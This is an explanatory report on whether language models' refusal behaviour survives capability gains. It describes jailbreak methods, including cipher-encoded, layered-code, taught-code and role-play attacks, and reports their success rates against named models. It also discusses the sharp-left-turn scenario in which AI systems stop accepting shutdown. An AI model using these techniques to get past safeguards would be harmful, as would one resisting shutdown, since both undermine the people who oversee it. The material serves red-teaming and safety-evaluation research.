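# Jailbreak resistance as a test of whether AI safety behaviour survives a capability gain

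## Safety behaviour, capability gains and the idea of a survival test

Companies that build large language models want them to write, program and reason about almost anything, but to refuse when someone asks for help with a crime or a weapon. A model's safety behaviour consists chiefly of refusing harmful requests. Developers keep making models more capable by enlarging them, training them to reason step by step, giving them more time to think, letting them read longer texts or replacing them with new releases. Each of these changes is a capability gain. Whether safety behaviour survives a capability gain intact is an open question in AI safety, but researchers can at least partly measure it.

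In this report, a survival test means scoring a model's safety behaviour before and after a capability gain and comparing the scores. Choosing the score is difficult because a tester can either make harmful requests directly and count how many the model fulfils, or first try hard to break down its refusals, and the two methods may give different results for the same model.

### The sharp left turn

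The worry behind the question extends well beyond refusals. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. Alignment here means the fit between what a system pursues and what its makers intended, and to generalise is to keep working in situations unlike those of training. Soares expects some team eventually to train a system that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He predicts that the system's alignment will prove shallow at the same moment, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

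His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for a single result, passing on their genes, through stand-ins such as hunger and the enjoyment of sex. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction directly, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Their intelligence carried over to new surroundings, but their behaviour no longer matched the result that selection had favoured.

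Soares also offers a reason for the asymmetry. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as many different sums teach the same arithmetic, so a learner moves towards general competence from almost any starting point. Nothing comparable moves its objectives towards the ones its makers prefer. Worse, a competent system has a motive to avoid shutdown whatever its objective is. In Soares's example, a company trains its systems to accept being switched off and to answer moral questions well, and concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the systems keep their skills but no longer accept shutdown.

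Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the argument into three claims:

1. Capabilities will generalise to many domains.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during this transition.
3. People will be unable to step in, either because they notice too late or because they cannot fix the problem in time.

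They treat as optional the ideas that all capabilities generalise at once and that the change is sudden. In one mechanism they propose, which is fairly close to current engineering, a system gains memory or a faster mode of thinking, and alignment schemes that had appeared to work stop working. One of the authors later said that a more widely shared account of AI risk probably needs only a weaker version of the second claim, in which alignment techniques fail in some way to carry over to more powerful systems.

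That weaker version is the one refusals can test, and *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measures a version of it with separate scores for ability and alignment failure. Refusals are still a limited proxy for what Soares had in mind, because they are behaviour in a conversation and his argument is about the goals of a system far more capable than its predecessors. He also said that improving scores on alignment measures before the sharp left turn would create a false sense of security, so repeated passes on survival tests would do little to change his mind, though he allows that seeing AI cross certain capability thresholds without such a turn might. A failed test would be more informative, since it would mean that trained behaviour can fall behind ability even after a modest gain.

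*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, includes the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision future AI will have.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from later training, for which Li and colleagues name two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers to which the second gives high scores. Both methods use a limited set of examples,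 so developers have to test how far the resulting safety behaviour extends beyond them. Mismatched generalisation is the suspicion that it extends less far than the model's abilities do.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this training has traditionally taught models a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's intent. They consider this strong against openly malicious requests but brittle when the wording obscures the intent. Since GPT-5, OpenAI, where they work, has instead trained models to aim for a safe answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who might be planning a holiday show or making an explosive. A model can often answer such a question safely at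 a general level.

A survival test based on refusal rates can be misleading, because a model that used to refuse and now gives a harmless partial answer has a lower refusal rate but may be no less safe. Counting harmful answers avoids this problem, and large developers now often report their results that way.

### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a major model release that September, defines the term in nearly the same way. Anthropic defines it more broadly, as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Classifiers and other monitors around a model are outer safeguards. They can improve while the model's own behaviour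 gets worse, so anyone asking whether safety training survived has to know whether a tester attacked the model itself or its outer safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one method that works for many harmful requests to the same model, and Anthropic counts this breadth as one of four factors that make a jailbreak severe.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Human testers do some of it, and other models do a growing share. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used a typical automated design on more than 600 pairs of models. An attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers, and a judge model grades the answers. The attacker uses this feedback to revise its approach. Afterwards, a second judge that takes no part in the attack decides which harmful requests the target fulfilled. An attack that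 changes in response to the target is adaptive. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that testers choose in advance and apply unchanged to every model.

The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a given attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends heavily on how attempts are counted. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone makes a request, a single attempt will almost always fail. But if the tester makes 392 attempts and counts the request as fulfilled when any of them succeeds, the chance of success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. One published comparison allowed 392 tries per request for one attack and a single try for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests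 from an earlier evaluation and put them, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. The earlier evaluators had reported a rate of 31% for single attempts. With fifty attempts at a setting that makes answers more random, the rate was 83%.

Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so fulfilling them is weak evidence about a model's safety.

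The judge adds errors of its own. If a is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to record is

recorded rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches) × a + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each records a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures would result if the judge caught 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second. So a new model that differs only in writing in a style the judge misreads will seem less safe or safer than the old one.

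### What counts as a capability gain

Researchers can study five kinds of gain today, and they differ in how much else changes along with the ability.

- **Larger scale.** Testers compare small and large models from one family. The developer has usually trained them by similar methods, though not necessarily with the same amount of safety training.
- **Reasoning training.** A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The best comparison is between a model and its own reasoning version, but the extra training alters the same network that holds the refusals, so a loss of safety could come from the new ability or from the retraining itself.
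- **More thinking time.** The same reasoning model gets a larger allowance of steps. Nothing in the network changes, which makes this the cleanest case.
- **A longer context window.** The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Testers can compare versions with different windows, or fill more and more of one window.
- **A new release.** Here almost everything changes at once. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had also given it new training against jailbreaks.

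With a new release, then, a good score after the capability gain shows that the developer's old and new safety work together kept up with the model, but not that the old safety training carried over. Users may care only whether safety kept up. The score is weaker evidence against Soares's claim, because he doubts that alignment carries over by itself and does not deny that developers can retrain the model.

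Whatever the capability gain, the rest of the measurement has to stay the same: the requests, the attack, the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success, the judge, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the state of the outer safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, gave every target the same system prompt so that all would start from a shared notion of safety. Developers find this consistency harder to maintain over a series of releases. OpenAI tells readers that they generally shouldn't compare scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change, and it publishes fresh scores for older models alongside those for the new one. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a set of known jailbreaks, OpenAI investigated the errors and attributed some of them to the graders.

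Keeping everything fixed can also bias the comparison towards a pass. OpenAI built its fixed attack set for Astra from prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says those earlier models should be expected to score badly on them. Astra has an advantage because the prompts were not written to defeat it. This is one reason to add adaptive attacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

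A model can also appear safe because it lacks ability. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which weak models often failed to produce harmful outputs because they were not good enough at the task. If a model can follow a disguised request only after a capability gain, its attack success rate may rise even though its tendency to refuse has not weakened. A tester can distinguish low ability from safety by computing the conditional refusal rate, the share of the harmful requests a model understands that it refuses.

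### Two candidate tests

Ordinary testing means measurement with no attack applied. Let H be the share of harmful requests, stated openly, that a model fulfils. (A tester could equally let H be the rate of misconduct on everyday tasks.) Let A be the attack success rate under a chosen attack with a chosen number of attempts. Safety behaviour survives a capability gain in ordinary testing if

H(after) ≤ H(before) + ε

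and it survives under attack if

A(after) ≤ A(before) + ε.

The tolerance ε is the most worsening the tester will accept, and it can differ between the two inequalities. Both limit only worsening, so a model that becomes safer passes.

Choosing ε takes some judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares it with the less capable Claude Fable 5 on openly harmful requests in seven languages, with outer safeguards off. Without a system prompt, the share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% to 94.67%, so H rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. This rise of 2.27 percentage points is well beyond the stated margins of error. The newer model fails if ε is one percentage point but passes if it is three. The rise looks larger in relative terms, since harmful responses became about 74% more frequent. Anthropic adds that it grades conservatively and that many of the flagged answers discouraged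 drug use but gave too much procedural detail. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer service, the harmless shares were 99.53% and 99.54%, and the newer model passes at almost any tolerance.

Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against both models, with a limit of 400 calls, and found them comparably robust. The outer safeguards were on, so the second inequality appears to hold for the whole system, but the test cannot settle whether the model's own training held. OpenAI reports a large improvement for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request a model didn't refuse counts as a successful attack, A fell from 41% to 8.5%.

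The number of attempts can by itself determine whether a model passes the test. Suppose a model's chance of giving a harmful answer rises from 0.1% to 0.2% per attempt, and that this chance is the same for every request and independent across attempts. On a single attempt, the rise is 0.1 percentage points, which is within any sensible ε. Over 400 attempts, A rises from about 33% to about 55%. OpenAI accordingly reports its adaptive tests as a function of the attacker's budget, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every attempt.

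Neither inequality implies the other. A model could keep refusing open requests as often as before but lose its resistance to disguised ones, which would leave H unchanged and raise A. It could also start answering more open requests while attacks continued to work 40% of the time. We would need evidence beyond the definitions to tell which failure gives the better warning about a more capable successor.

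## The theoretical case: why new abilities could undo old safety training

The best-known argument for expecting new abilities to weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). They proposed that jailbreaks exploit two faults in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They built attacks on each fault and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming. When they stated the requests openly, each GPT model fulfilled one and Claude fulfilled none. When they tried 28 attacks on each request, every model fulfilled every request under at least one attack.

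### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. For example, a harmful request may come with innocent-looking instructions about how to word the answer. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, and has learned from ordinary text that an answer usually continues once it has begun. Both habits make a refusal less likely. One attack of this kind succeeded on 25% of the requests with GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions, it succeeded on none, so the strangeness of the prompt can't have been the whole cause.

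They argue that a larger model will not fix this, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training objective GPT-4 inherited. Simplified, the training maximises

(predicted human approval) − β × (departure from the original model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Safety enters only through approval. A larger model trained on the same sum will still give up some safety wherever the other terms outweigh it.

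That is a reason to expect the conflict to persist, but not to get worse. Role-play attacks, which exploit the conflict, worked less well on the stronger model. The most effective one succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. GPT-4 had also had more safety training, which may account for all of the improvement. Claude v1.3 withstood nearly all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless question framed as role-play.

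### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage, uses far more varied material than safety training does, so a model picks up skills that no safety example exercised. If a harmful request depends on one of those skills, the model can follow it but may not refuse it. Encoded text is the standard example. Large models learned to read some encodings during pretraining, but safety training probably contained few, if any, requests written in them. Attackers can exploit the same gap by asking for unusual output formats or by combining several unrelated tasks in one prompt.

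An attacker looks for harmful requests that a model can act on but that its refusals don't cover. A capability gain widens the range of inputs the model can act on. If its refusals cover only the same inputs as before, the attacker has more such requests to find, even though the model still refuses everything it used to refuse. This argument is close to Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about a model's goals.

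Attackers can also combine disguises. Ten disguises can be used in 1,023 ways if at least one is applied, and an eleventh raises the total to 2,047. Wei and colleagues expected the number of combinations to grow in this way as models get larger, and combinations were among the most effective attacks they tried. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

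The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because outsiders can't inspect the companies' models to check whether encoded requests lay outside the safety training. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) propose a different explanation, which they call computational overload. A model that has to translate a code, compose an answer and judge whether the request is harmful may judge badly because the translation uses much of its limited computation. They found that models also did worse on ordinary exam questions written in the same codes.

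The two explanations lead to different predictions for a survival test. If overload is the cause, a more capable model should find a given code easier and have more capacity left for judging harm, so its refusals should recover without new safety training, at least until the attacker moves to a harder code. If safety training didn't cover such inputs, spare capacity won't help by itself.

Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't block a request written in an encoding it can't read, and human graders may struggle with disguised text as well. Wei and colleagues also expected attackers to use a model's own abilities against it, and they had GPT-4 do part of the work for one of their own attacks.

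A filter may need to be as capable as the model it guards, but that may not be enough. Huang and colleagues attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, while it was guarded by filters built from different models. A filter built from Sonnet itself lowered the attack success rate of 73.8% by only 10 percentage points. One built from the weaker Claude 3 Haiku lowered it nearly to zero, but also blocked 96% of harmless requests.

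### Why a more capable model might be harder to jailbreak

The opposing argument is that robustness could rise with capability. A model that understands a request better should also be better at noticing why the person is making it. It may also apply a rule more consistently, including to cases its training never covered.

Researchers at OpenAI are the main proponents of this view. Their paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes earlier failures partly to models having to answer instantly, and partly to their having to infer safety standards from labelled examples. OpenAI instead taught its o1 reasoning model the text of the standards and trained it to reason about them before answering. In the paper's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and o1 decodes it, recognises that the user wants help hiding from the police, and refuses. Wei and colleagues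 had named this cipher as one that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow but GPT-5 might. In this case o1 could follow the cipher and still refused, but OpenAI chose the example and had given o1 new safety training designed around reasoning, so it is little evidence that old safety training carries over on its own.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, also writing from OpenAI, spell out what a safe response under attack requires:

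- The model can separate the parts of what it reads, such as a user's instructions and the text of a web page.
- Rules exist about what it should and shouldn't produce.
- The model knows the rules.
- It can apply them to cases unlike its training examples, since an attacker will supply exactly those.

They claim that extra thinking helps the model apply the rules, but not that it helps with the other conditions. They compare the rules to law and the model to a judge. A better judge applies clear law more reliably but can't be expected to close its loopholes. Their gains from thinking time came mainly where the rule was unambiguous. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, likewise found that the benefit depends heavily on the setting.

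The two camps hardly disagree about the effect of scale alone. Zaremba and colleagues concede that more pretraining has brought limited gains in robustness, if any, when developers don't also train against attacks. They base their optimism on reasoning, and the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 were not reasoning models.

Panfilov and colleagues make the broader claim that more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and at reasoning about what users intend. In their study, more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues also mention a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues of AI systems that nobody can jailbreak, but note that it came without empirical evidence.

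A safety score that rises with capability is ambiguous evidence for this view. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, or standard test sets, correlate closely with general capability. One benchmark of conversational quality, which they class as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 0.79. These correlations don't show whether greater capability makes models safer or whether the benchmarks mostly measure capability.

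Understanding a risk does not guarantee a safe response either. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that listen to speech, includes cases where the safe answer depends on who is talking. Weaker models often missed the cue, while stronger models often noticed it but still did not respond safely. One model answered a child's question about tools directly in 59.5% of cases, even though the cue was audible and the model knew the safe response. Nobody was attacking these models, so the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it is not limited to jailbreaks.

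*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that extra thinking adds more robustness the closer the components of an attack are to the model's training data. A model could then reason its way to refusing a new combination of familiar parts, but gain little against a wholly unfamiliar kind of input. The hypothesis also predicts that models which are already robust gain the most, so greater ability would amplify existing safety training but do little for a model that had hardly any.

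### Three factors in the attack success rate

Much of the pessimistic argument concerns what a model becomes able to understand, and much of the optimistic one concerns what it does once it has understood. An attack success rate combines both, along with the quality of the answer. For a given set of harmful requests under a given attack,

A = u × c × q,

where u is the share of requests that the model understands, c is the share of understood requests that it complies with, and q is the share of those attempts in which it answers competently. The identity is exact as long as a model never fulfils a request it hasn't understood.

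Only compliance, c, bears on alignment, because understanding and competence are abilities. If a model either refuses or complies with every request it understands, its refusal rate on those requests is 1 − c. Safe partial answers would need a third category. If Huang and colleagues are right about overload, even c is an imperfect measure, since a model might comply because it lacked the capacity to judge the request.

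In an invented example, a tester encodes 1,000 harmful requests and sends them to a weak model and its stronger successor. For simplicity, both models answer competently whenever they comply, so q = 1.

| Invented figures | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Understood | 50 | 900 |
| Understood and refused | 5 | 540 |
| Fulfilled | 45 | 360 |
| Attack success rate | 4.5% | 36% |
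| Conditional refusal rate | 10% | 60% |

A tester who looks only at the eightfold rise in the attack success rate would conclude that safety behaviour did not survive the gain, even though the conditional refusal rate rose from 10% to 60%, which means the successor is much more inclined to refuse. Both rates rose because understanding increased 18-fold while compliance fell from 90% to 40%, and 18 × 40/90 = 8. Someone worried about misuse has good reason to care about the extra 315 harmful answers, whatever produced them. But the eightfold rise is the wrong figure for judging whether a trained disposition to refuse carries over to new abilities.

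The weak model's "before" score of 4.5% is misleading. It makes the model look safe, but the model complied with 45 of the 50 requests it could read, and the other 950 failed because it couldn't read them. A tester who uses 4.5% as the baseline credits safety training with protection that came from a lack of skill, and will later blame the capability gain for a weakness the model already had.

If the successor had kept the weak model's 10% conditional refusal rate, it would have fulfilled 810 requests. Because it understood so many more requests than the weak model, it would have to refuse 95% of those it understood just to hold the attack success rate at 4.5%.

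The rise to 60% could also come entirely from requests that only the strong model understood. The 50 requests that the weak model understood were probably the easiest to read, and the strong model's average includes 850 others. If the strong model refused only 5 of the original 50 and 535 of the rest, it would still reach the same total of 540 without improving on the requests that both models understood. Comparing the models on only those shared requests avoids the problem but leaves a small sample.

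The sample of requests that a model understands can be very small. On one kind of encoded request, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 1 of 32, refused 2 and gave unclear replies to 29, while GPT-4 fulfilled 11 and refused 21. Attack success therefore rose elevenfold. If a clear reply is taken to mean that the model understood the request, both models refused about two-thirds of the requests they understood, though GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is based on only three requests.

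Unclear replies show only roughly what a model has understood. A better check is to send harmless questions in the same disguise, as Wei and colleagues did with one question. If the model can't answer those, its failure on harmful ones is not evidence of safety. If it refuses them, it may be refusing anything that looks strange. A tester can also ask directly about the feature that matters, as *VoxSafeBench* did by asking whether a voice belonged to a child or an adult. Huang and colleagues sorted failed attacks into refusals, incoherent replies and unhelpful ones, and counted only the refusals as safety mechanisms working.

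The same difficulty arises with agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests agents that operate phones. In one category of cases, a model took neither the safe action nor the unsafe one, because it failed to do anything useful. A test that counted only unsafe actions would give this model a perfect score, even though it would score zero for safe actions.

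Leaving out invalid outputs creates its own uncertainty. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of resistance to planted instructions that scores only valid outputs. The percentage of outputs that were valid ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. At 38.7%, a model's score over all outputs can vary by 61.3 percentage points, depending on whether the tester counts invalid outputs as safe or as successful attacks.

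Differences in competence can distort a comparison even when understanding and compliance stay the same. Wei and colleagues counted harmful, on-topic answers without grading their quality, so their rates largely leave out q. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a widely used benchmark, tells graders to heavily penalise an encoded answer that the model has garbled. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that the benchmark's automated judge first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. This helps separate compliance from competence.

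One dataset that Mu used contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under various jailbreaks. None of them are refusals, but human labellers judged only 73 (22%) successful. In some of the other cases, the model may have misunderstood the request rather than carried it out poorly. But if a successor understood and complied just as often, and gave competent answers 44% of the time instead of 22%, the attack success rate would double even though the model refused no less often.

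## Experiments with encoded requests

An encoded harmful request can't get past a model's refusals if the model can't read the code. Encoded requests are therefore the clearest example of a capability-dependent attack, a jailbreak that works only if the model has a skill that weaker models lack. Experiments since 2023 show convincingly that stronger models can read more codes, but show much less clearly whether stronger models are more willing to fulfil a harmful request once they have read it.

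### CipherChat

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) wrote harmful requests in several well-known codes and sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, a method they called CipherChat. They used 199 requests from each of 11 areas, such as crime and insults, in both English and Chinese. With the most effective English code, 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unsafe on average, compared with 72.1% of GPT-4's. With the most effective Chinese code, the figures were 17.4% and 45.2%. They concluded that more powerful models give less safe replies in code.

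But the weaker model often couldn't use the codes. Human checkers read 50 replies per code to requests about crime and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. In three of the four English codes, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were valid, compared with 24%, 86% and 94% of GPT-4's. In the fourth, the most effective overall, 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and all of GPT-4's were valid. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies to 37.2% of the crime requests in that code, and GPT-4 to 68.3%. If every unsafe reply was also valid, about 78% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's valid replies were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's. Fifty replies are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the ten-point difference, but these results give no sign that GPT-4 was less inclined than GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse requests it had read.

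In a second attack from the same study, Yuan and colleagues kept similar accompanying text but left the requests in ordinary language, so the models had nothing to decode. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly all the replies were valid, so GPT-4 was more compliant under this attack, but its skill with codes can't be the reason. The accompanying text encouraged unsafe answers, and GPT-4 was better at following instructions, which looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation. In the most effective English code, changing only the accompanying text cut GPT-4's unsafe rate from 68.3% to 2.0%.

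Smaller experiments with other models included one on Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. It gave valid replies to 96% of requests in one code, and none of the replies were unsafe. So even then, a model could read a code without doing what the coded text asked.

In the CipherChat experiments, Yuan and colleagues also found that neither model could use a letter code the researchers had invented, even after more than ten examples. They inferred that models depend on codes they met in pretraining. If that were true, developers could list the codes in common use and add each to safety training. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, found much the same limit when they gave five models one example of each of nine codes. By then, however, other researchers had shown that models could learn new codes with more instruction.

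### Codes taught within the prompt

Huang and colleagues, who proposed the overload explanation, presented bijection learning at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Their attack generates a random code and teaches it to the model within the prompt, so success doesn't depend on what the model saw in pretraining. They can also adjust the code's difficulty, from ordinary English at the lowest setting to text in which nothing looks familiar at the highest.

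An attack that uses a fixed code may fail on a weak model because the model can't decode it, and on a strong model because the code is nearly as clear to it as plain English. A tester who can adjust the code's difficulty can find the setting at which each model is most vulnerable and compare the models' vulnerability at those settings.

In a sample of 35 requests with six attempts each, attacks succeeded most often when the code was moderately difficult. When the code was easy, the smaller models read the requests and refused them. As it became harder, refusals fell to zero while incoherent and unhelpful replies became more common, until the models could no longer use the code. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on exam questions in the same codes, to measure ability independently of refusals. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, attacks had a higher peak success rate against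 the more capable model, and that peak came at a higher exam score. Unlike the others, Google's Gemini models became more vulnerable as the codes got easier, with no peak at moderate difficulty.

The results on a larger set of 320 requests are less clear-cut. The comparison column in the table below shows the share of requests that succeeded when written in at least one of eleven codes from earlier research.

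| Model | Eleven earlier codes | Taught code | Attempts with taught code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.7% | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.8% | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 59.1% | 40 |

Opus did slightly better than the weaker Haiku against the taught code, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini even though it faced more attempts. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Huang and colleagues that more capable models are "more severely jailbroken". The trend is clearer in the 35-request sample, but each request there accounts for almost three percentage points.

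In the Claude rows, the result of a survival test depends on the choice of attack. The success rate of the earlier codes, a fixed attack set, halves between Haiku and Sonnet, so a tester using them would conclude that safety behaviour had improved. But when the code is tuned to each model, the success rate is slightly higher for Sonnet. The most effective codes for Opus and Sonnet were also of a harder type than the best one for Haiku, so the weakness may have moved to inputs that the earlier codes didn't cover. Both differences are reversed in the GPT-4o pair, so these five models don't establish a rule.

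The gradual loss of refusals fits mismatched generalisation about as well as it fits overload. Huang and colleagues take it as support for overload because models still refused requests in the easy versions of randomly generated codes, which are very unlikely to appear in any safety training. But an easy version leaves much of the English intact, so safety training on English may still cover it.

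### New and layered codes

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, disputed CipherChat's conclusion about invented codes. In a later version of the study, they tested six models, including GPT-5, on 50 harmful requests and recorded how often each model decoded the request and how often the attack succeeded. The table gives their results for an invented code that works on whole words.

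| Model | Requests decoded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0% |

All six models could read many of the requests, but the larger or newer ones mostly fulfilled fewer. Handa and colleagues remark that when two models decode about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. Results from their second set of requests cast doubt on this. The same code succeeded on 51% of those requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 62% with Llama 3.1 70B and 77% with GPT-4o, reversing the three models' order from the first set. All three again decoded at least 86% of the requests.

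The researchers then encoded the text in a second code on top of the first. For GPT-4o, the most effective combination lowered the decoding rate from 98% to 92% but raised the jailbreak success rate from 40% to 78%. If the model understood only the requests it decoded, the share of understood requests that it fulfilled rose from about 41% to 85%. Better decoding can't explain this increase, because the decoding rate fell slightly. The extra layer may have overloaded GPT-4o, or it may have taken the input further from anything in its safety training.

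GPT-5 is the main counterexample to the view that better decoding brings greater vulnerability. With eight of the nine single codes, it decoded between 38% and 80% of requests and fulfilled none. With the ninth, it decoded only 6%, and the attack succeeded on 4%. With layered codes, the highest success rate was 8% (four of 50 requests). Handa and colleagues present this as a sign that stronger reasoning makes more complex attacks possible, but GPT-5 was by far the hardest of the six models to jailbreak. It also answered harmless requests correctly when they contained the same alarming words, so it wasn't refusing everything in code. The smaller reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, reached 72% with layered codes. Part of that figure is due to errors by the automated judge, which often marked replies as unsafe because of material in the model's written reasoning.

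Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) focused on reasoning models in *Three Minds, One Legend*. They first sent 1,583 harmful requests to OpenAI's o4-mini in nine codes, one at a time. In eight of the codes, o4-mini decoded at least 97.9% of the requests, and the attack succeeded on 15.8% to 27.5%. The remaining 72.5% to 84.2% is therefore close to a conditional refusal rate, meaning the share of decoded requests that the model refused. It may be a few points too high because it includes some failures to decode and perhaps some poor answers.

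The ninth code was much harder for o4-mini, which recovered only 45% of the requests and fulfilled 15.2%, the lowest attack success rate of any code. If it fulfilled only requests it had recovered, it complied with about 34% of those, a higher share than for any of the easier codes. So this code looks safest by attack success rate, even though o4-mini refused least often when it could read the request.

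Trying several codes also helped, since 81% of the requests succeeded in at least one of the nine. Nguyen and colleagues then kept 125 requests that o4-mini had refused every time and attacked seven model configurations with layered codes, changing the combination in response to failures. Success rates ranged from 79.2% to 100%, with 80.8% for o4-mini and 85.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An adaptive attacker could therefore overcome refusals that had held against single codes. The figures are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the test included only requests that o4-mini had refused.

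When the researchers chose the layers at random instead, the attack's success rose over the first few layers and fell from the fourth onward, as the models became less able to decode the request. Bijection learning produced the same rise and fall. In both experiments, the attack worked best when the code was hard enough to weaken refusals but the model could still read it.

### Growth in decoding ability

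Decoding skill has improved quickly. In April 2025, the best model scored only 45.14 on *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark that tests decoding alone, and scores differed widely between ordinary chat models and reasoning models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish in newly taught codes, whereas several later models could communicate in them, often with weaker safety behaviour.

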